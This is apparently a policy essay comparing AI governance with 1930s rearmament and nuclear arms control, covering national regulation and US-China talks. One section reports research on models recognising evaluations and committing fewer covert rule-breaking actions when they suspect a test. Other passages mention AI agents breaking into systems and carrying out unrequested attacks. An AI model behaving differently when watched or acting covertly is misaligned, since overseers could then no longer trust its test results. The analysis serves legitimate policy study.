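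Weaker partisanship is a more promising explanation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology had no significant effect on support for regulating AI, although pooling seven countries could hide a divide in one of them. An older German survey suggests there may be a divide in Germany. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the survey's 1,506 interviews from June 2023 and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the planned EU rules were adequate. The second result is partly circular, since people who think a law is too strict will tend to want fewer laws.

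The shared chairmanship of Australia's committee made it easier for Albanese to act, but low partisanship is not enough. Britain's main parties have not split over frontier AI as America's have, yet Britain still has no bill. A government that does not want to legislate can delay a bill even without party conflict. In the American states, Democrats sponsored four of nine similar bills on AI transparency, Republicans sponsored four, and the two parties sponsored one together (German Marshall Fund, *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*).

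Proportional representation gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes, so governments usually have to bargain with other parties. That might produce steadier policy on slow-building dangers. The countries in the table fit this idea fairly well, but others fit it badly. New Zealand has proportional elections and has chosen to rely on existing laws. South Korea has had a binding AI law since January 2026, though it elects most of its legislators from single-member districts. Britain's voting system also gave Labour a majority large enough to pass an AI bill at any time.

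The lack of a large domestic industry seems to matter more. France and Germany opposed the rules for general-purpose models when they had young developers to protect, and Mistral later asked for a pause. Australia has no such company and is used to regulating American ones. In November it passed a law that fines internet platforms up to 5% of global turnover for failing to deal with harmful content (*Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, 2026). South Korea is again an exception, since it has sizeable AI companies. Britain shows that a government may also hold back to attract an industry, or to stay on good terms with the country that has one.

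Australia has similar hopes. It wants companies to train models there, partly because it expects to gain more influence over them, but a developer that dislikes the conditions can train elsewhere. To address this, the committee's final report in late November suggested that its evaluators have "employee-like access" to a developer's work, and that companies training abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of safety institutes (Piper Alderman, *Australia’s AI Inquiry*, 2026). If parliament agrees, tests by Britain's institute could carry legal weight in Australia before they do in Britain.

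## Where the comparison with a foreign military threat fails

People who want democracies to act faster on AI often compare it with an approaching war, and the strongest version of the comparison is with British rearmament in the 1930s. In both cases, a capability grows quickly while leaders disagree about how dangerous it is. Preparations take years, and a government that starts late cannot make up the lost time. Machine tools ordered in 1934 would have been useful in 1939 under almost any forecast of German strength, and by the same reasoning, inspectors trained in 2026 would be useful in 2029 whichever forecast of AI proved right.

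The Spectator's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026), written by the campaign group ControlAI, uses Winston Churchill to shame the British government for its mild response to Claude Mythos Preview. It praises a 1924 essay in which he predicted weapons that the League of Nations could not control, and a 1931 essay on the energy in atoms, but doesn't mention his speeches about the German air force. But in 1928, Churchill persuaded the cabinet to make the Ten Year Rule renew itself daily. His foresight about weapons science did not enable him to judge when Britain should start paying for defences.

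Some campaigners argue that governments won't need a disaster to convince them that AI is dangerous. Most disasters spare the politicians who failed to prevent them, but an AI system that escaped human control might kill everyone, so these campaigners think leaders who recognized the risk would treat it as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. Their best precedent is the atomic bomb, because governments understood its power before anyone had detonated one. But the American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could, partly for fear that Germany would build one first, so the precedent is awkward for people who want restraint.

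### What the nuclear precedent can support

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics point out that a bomb is a single kind of weapon, while AI is a general-purpose technology that private companies develop and outsiders struggle to detect. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful without a close match. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is much weaker evidence that a policy that worked for uranium would work for software. It is also only one case, and researchers cannot observe what would have happened if governments had chosen differently.

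In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. According to work that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in the American lead. *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, recounts that the Soviets had their own bomb by 1949 and that effective treaties came only after the Cuban missile crisis and two decades of escalation. Both governments understood the danger, which was enough for a radical plan to be seriously considered but not for them to trust each other.

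The rearmament comparison explains why waiting can be harmful, but it is a poor guide to what a government should do about AI, because the danger has a different source and different measures would reduce it.

### A home-grown danger

Unlike the Luftwaffe, which brought Britain no tax revenue in 1935, AI developers bring investment, jobs and products that people use every day. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) mentions capital spending of up to $9 trillion over the next five years. In November 2026 Donald Trump urged communities to welcome data centres: "Make them pay your community, but take advantage. Don't shut them off." He also announced penalties for companies that tried to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

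Rearmament hurt some exporters, but it gave aircraft makers large orders. A strict limit on AI development would hurt some of the country's most valuable companies, and few other firms would profit from it. Those companies' customers would lose something too.

A government has far more legal power over its own companies than over a foreign air force. Congress can require American developers to admit inspectors, a power Baldwin did not have over German factories. This makes domestic safety regulation a better model than rearmament for many purposes. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, Ferguson notes, every American nuclear utility joined an industry safety institute. He quotes Andy Hall's four conditions for such arrangements to work: independent expert assessment, a penalty for staying out, broad participation, and an outside authority whose backing gives the assessments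 weight. The voluntary White House accord has no penalty for leaving and no such authority behind it.

Hatz found that writers who studied nuclear power and aviation were fairly optimistic about regulating AI domestically. Some propose that developers should have to show that certain risks are below a set threshold, as nuclear operators do. But engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from long experience, and nobody has comparable data on how often a new frontier model will escape control.

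### No enemy to deter

Deterrence works on someone who wants something and can be frightened out of trying to take it. Part of the danger from AI fits that description, since criminals and hostile governments may use AI deliberately, but an AI agent that breaks into a company because its developer ran a badly contained test does not. People disagree about whether AI systems have goals in any meaningful sense, but threatening to retaliate against one would achieve nothing either way.

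The famous argument for rearmament, that weakness invites attack, also doesn't apply when there is no enemy. Restraint was useless or worse against Hitler, since Germany's air force would have been no smaller if Britain had stopped building aircraft. But a developer that stops training a more capable AI model directly reduces the danger of an accident, because that model does not exist, at least until a competitor trains one.

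Support for restraint is harder to win without a foreign enemy. The occupation of Prague convinced British ministers of Hitler's intentions within weeks. The Hugging Face break-in convinced far fewer people, because while some took it as evidence that the technology was dangerous, others attributed it to a test in which agents were told to look for weaknesses. Voters can still rally against AI companies, as several Democratic candidates hoped in November 2026. But a campaign against big business mostly divides the parties along existing lines, whereas a foreign enemy tends to unite them.

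### Defences that add to the danger

Rearmament gave Britain weapons it lacked, whereas precaution means giving up a technology that a country could have. Politicians therefore find it natural to respond to a dangerous AI capability by acquiring more of it. On 20 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

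This makes some sense, because the same models help defenders. But staying ahead requires ever more capable models, and each could escape from a test or be obtained by people who would misuse it. Stafford and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, built a mathematical model of a technology race in which investing in safety could raise the total risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. That result depends on how competitors respond, so it is a reason to guard against this possibility but not to stop investing in safety.

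Radar detected bombers without adding to the threat, and some defences against AI are similar. Network operators, for example, can install internal barriers without training a stronger model. A vaccine stockpile protects people whether a pathogen came from a bat, a laboratory or an AI-assisted terrorist.

### Aircraft counts and model tests

Counting German aircraft was difficult, and counting Soviet missiles was harder until satellites photographed the likely sites. But photographing a missile does not change it, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*.

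*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Each model was scored on how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange, so guessing would give 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models at 83%, while a simple human comparison reached 92%.

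A model that can recognise a test may not act on that knowledge. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, examined this question. Training OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, for example by hiding information from its user, reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across the study's tests. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer, while its absence made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

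These studies used artificial situations and models that are now old, and a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences its behaviour. A model that recognises an unrealistic scenario may just be reasoning well. The results show that a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, though not that today's models conceal dangerous abilities. This does not weaken the evidence from a bad result, such as when Britain's AI Security Institute saw OpenAI's Astra carry out simulated attacks that nobody had requested. Analysts searching for Soviet missiles faced the same problem, since finding one proved more than finding none.

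Governments can count chips more easily than they can measure what an AI model is able to do. Hatz describes proposals to monitor advanced chips much as inspectors monitor nuclear material, since chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers she reviews, thinks governments could make the problem of verifying an AI treaty no harder than the one they managed with nuclear weapons, if they develop the methods early. But chips emit no radiation to detect, and anyone who obtains the files of a finished model can copy it without repeating the training. A count of chips also measures only what a developer could build. Estimates based on factory floor space misled American analysts about Soviet bombers for the same reason.

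### Warnings from people who sell the product

Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from its developers, whereas nobody who warned the British about German bombers was selling the bombers. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development.

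James Lewis alleged threat inflation in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary that predates the 2026 incidents. He called the existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact" and the latest in a series of failed panics, including predictions of famine and overpopulation. He wrote that companies and commentators had learned that frightening stories win attention, and that fear could lead to regulation that slowed growth and hurt poorer people most. A large developer also has a motive he does not mention, because complicated rules are easier for it to follow than for a new competitor.

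Lewis is right to be suspicious of a warning that also serves as an advertisement. But he chose only predictions that he thought had failed, and a list of ignored warnings would be just as easy to write. One of his examples is also doubtful. He compares a prediction that a pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions with a Covid toll of 7 million, which counts only deaths officially attributed to the disease. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

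Many people who warn about AI do not sell it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take former employees' shares. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

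Only about 15% of the researchers invited to that survey replied, and skill at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects. Independent critics can also have a financial interest, since a campaign group like ControlAI raises money by warning people. So disinterested warnings are evidence against the accusation of salesmanship, but they don't show that the danger is large. Whether outsiders can check a claim is usually more useful to know than whether its source has a motive, because people with a motive can still be closest to the truth, as the US Army and Navy were about Soviet missiles. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI did, and METR investigated it separately, so the basic facts don't depend on OpenAI's word.

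### Laws written for last year's models

The Spectator article compares AI with Covid in February 2020, when case numbers were low but doubling every few days. The best-known measure of AI's growth is METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute, which required a higher success rate, and Anthropic both later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

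These estimates differ greatly in what they imply for a legislature that needs 18 months to pass a law and put it into effect.

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over 18 months |
| --- | --- |
| 196 days | about 7 times |
| Four months | about 23 times |
| 89 days | about 70 times |

Nobody knows whether any of these rates will continue. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and it says its current set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by spring 2026. Ferguson lists limits that could slow progress, including chip factories, electricity and investors' money. Forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive vary even more. ControlAI writes that many experts expect superintelligence within two to five years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a median expert forecast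 of 2050 for a less extreme milestone, AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century. The institute also warned that its experts seemed to be underestimating recent progress.

AI and military threats can both grow rapidly. Germany's air budget nearly quintupled in two years, doubling about every ten months, and Britain struggled to keep its equipment current. But an old fighter could still train pilots, whereas a law with an outdated computing threshold may miss the most dangerous models.

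### China and the argument for speed

The military comparison works better for competition with China. China's government has intentions that other governments can try to influence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its adversaries. If AI brings a large military advantage, a country that slows down for safety could be at the mercy of one that did not. In that case, the lesson many people draw from the 1930s, to arm early, becomes an argument for building powerful AI faster.

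Trump made this argument in May when he postponed his AI order. "We're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to do anything to get in the way of that. Ferguson quotes Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC network, as saying that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its donors have an obvious interest in that conclusion, as the Air Force had in claims of a missile gap. Officials' own descriptions of the American lead also weaken the case for haste. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. If so, the United States could give up part of its lead to work on testing and safeguards and still be ahead.

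However, a lead in chips is not the same as a lead in models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, because each is tempted to take risks to get ahead. Ferguson concludes from the Cold War that the United States and China should move quickly to AI arms control, which would also reduce the pressure on American companies to race one another.

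The United States has mostly tried to slow China without slowing itself. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November, and that China objected. Export controls may preserve the American lead, but they make cooperation on safety look less fair to China. The Soviet Union likewise suspected that the Baruch Plan was unfair.

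Other countries have not divided into Cold War camps either. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for AI, and a Chinese-led organisation with 37 members. Australia signed the American group's declaration in November and within days agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety.

### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI despite their rivalry. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and that the discussion did not cover chip controls. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first formal AI dialogue that month. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that Trump was publicly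 rejecting guardrails at the time. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which differ mainly in that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. VOA notes that the new agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult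 even with good will, because a satellite cannot show whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details. This was a striking change, because he had said regulation would help China win. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to hold such talks, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

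An incident channel is a more modest aim, and it suits a danger that neither government intends. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, American officials would need to persuade China that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. A hotline would let them say so quickly, although China would still have to decide whether to believe them. The two sides must also agree on what counts as an incident. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed subjects it expected at the next round of talks, including common definitions of serious risk, deadlines for reporting, and consequences for failing to report. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, gave the date of that round as 27 November.

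Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal requirement. A hotline between governments also wouldn't help if a company had not yet noticed what its own agents had done, as happened in the first weeks after the Medicare breach.
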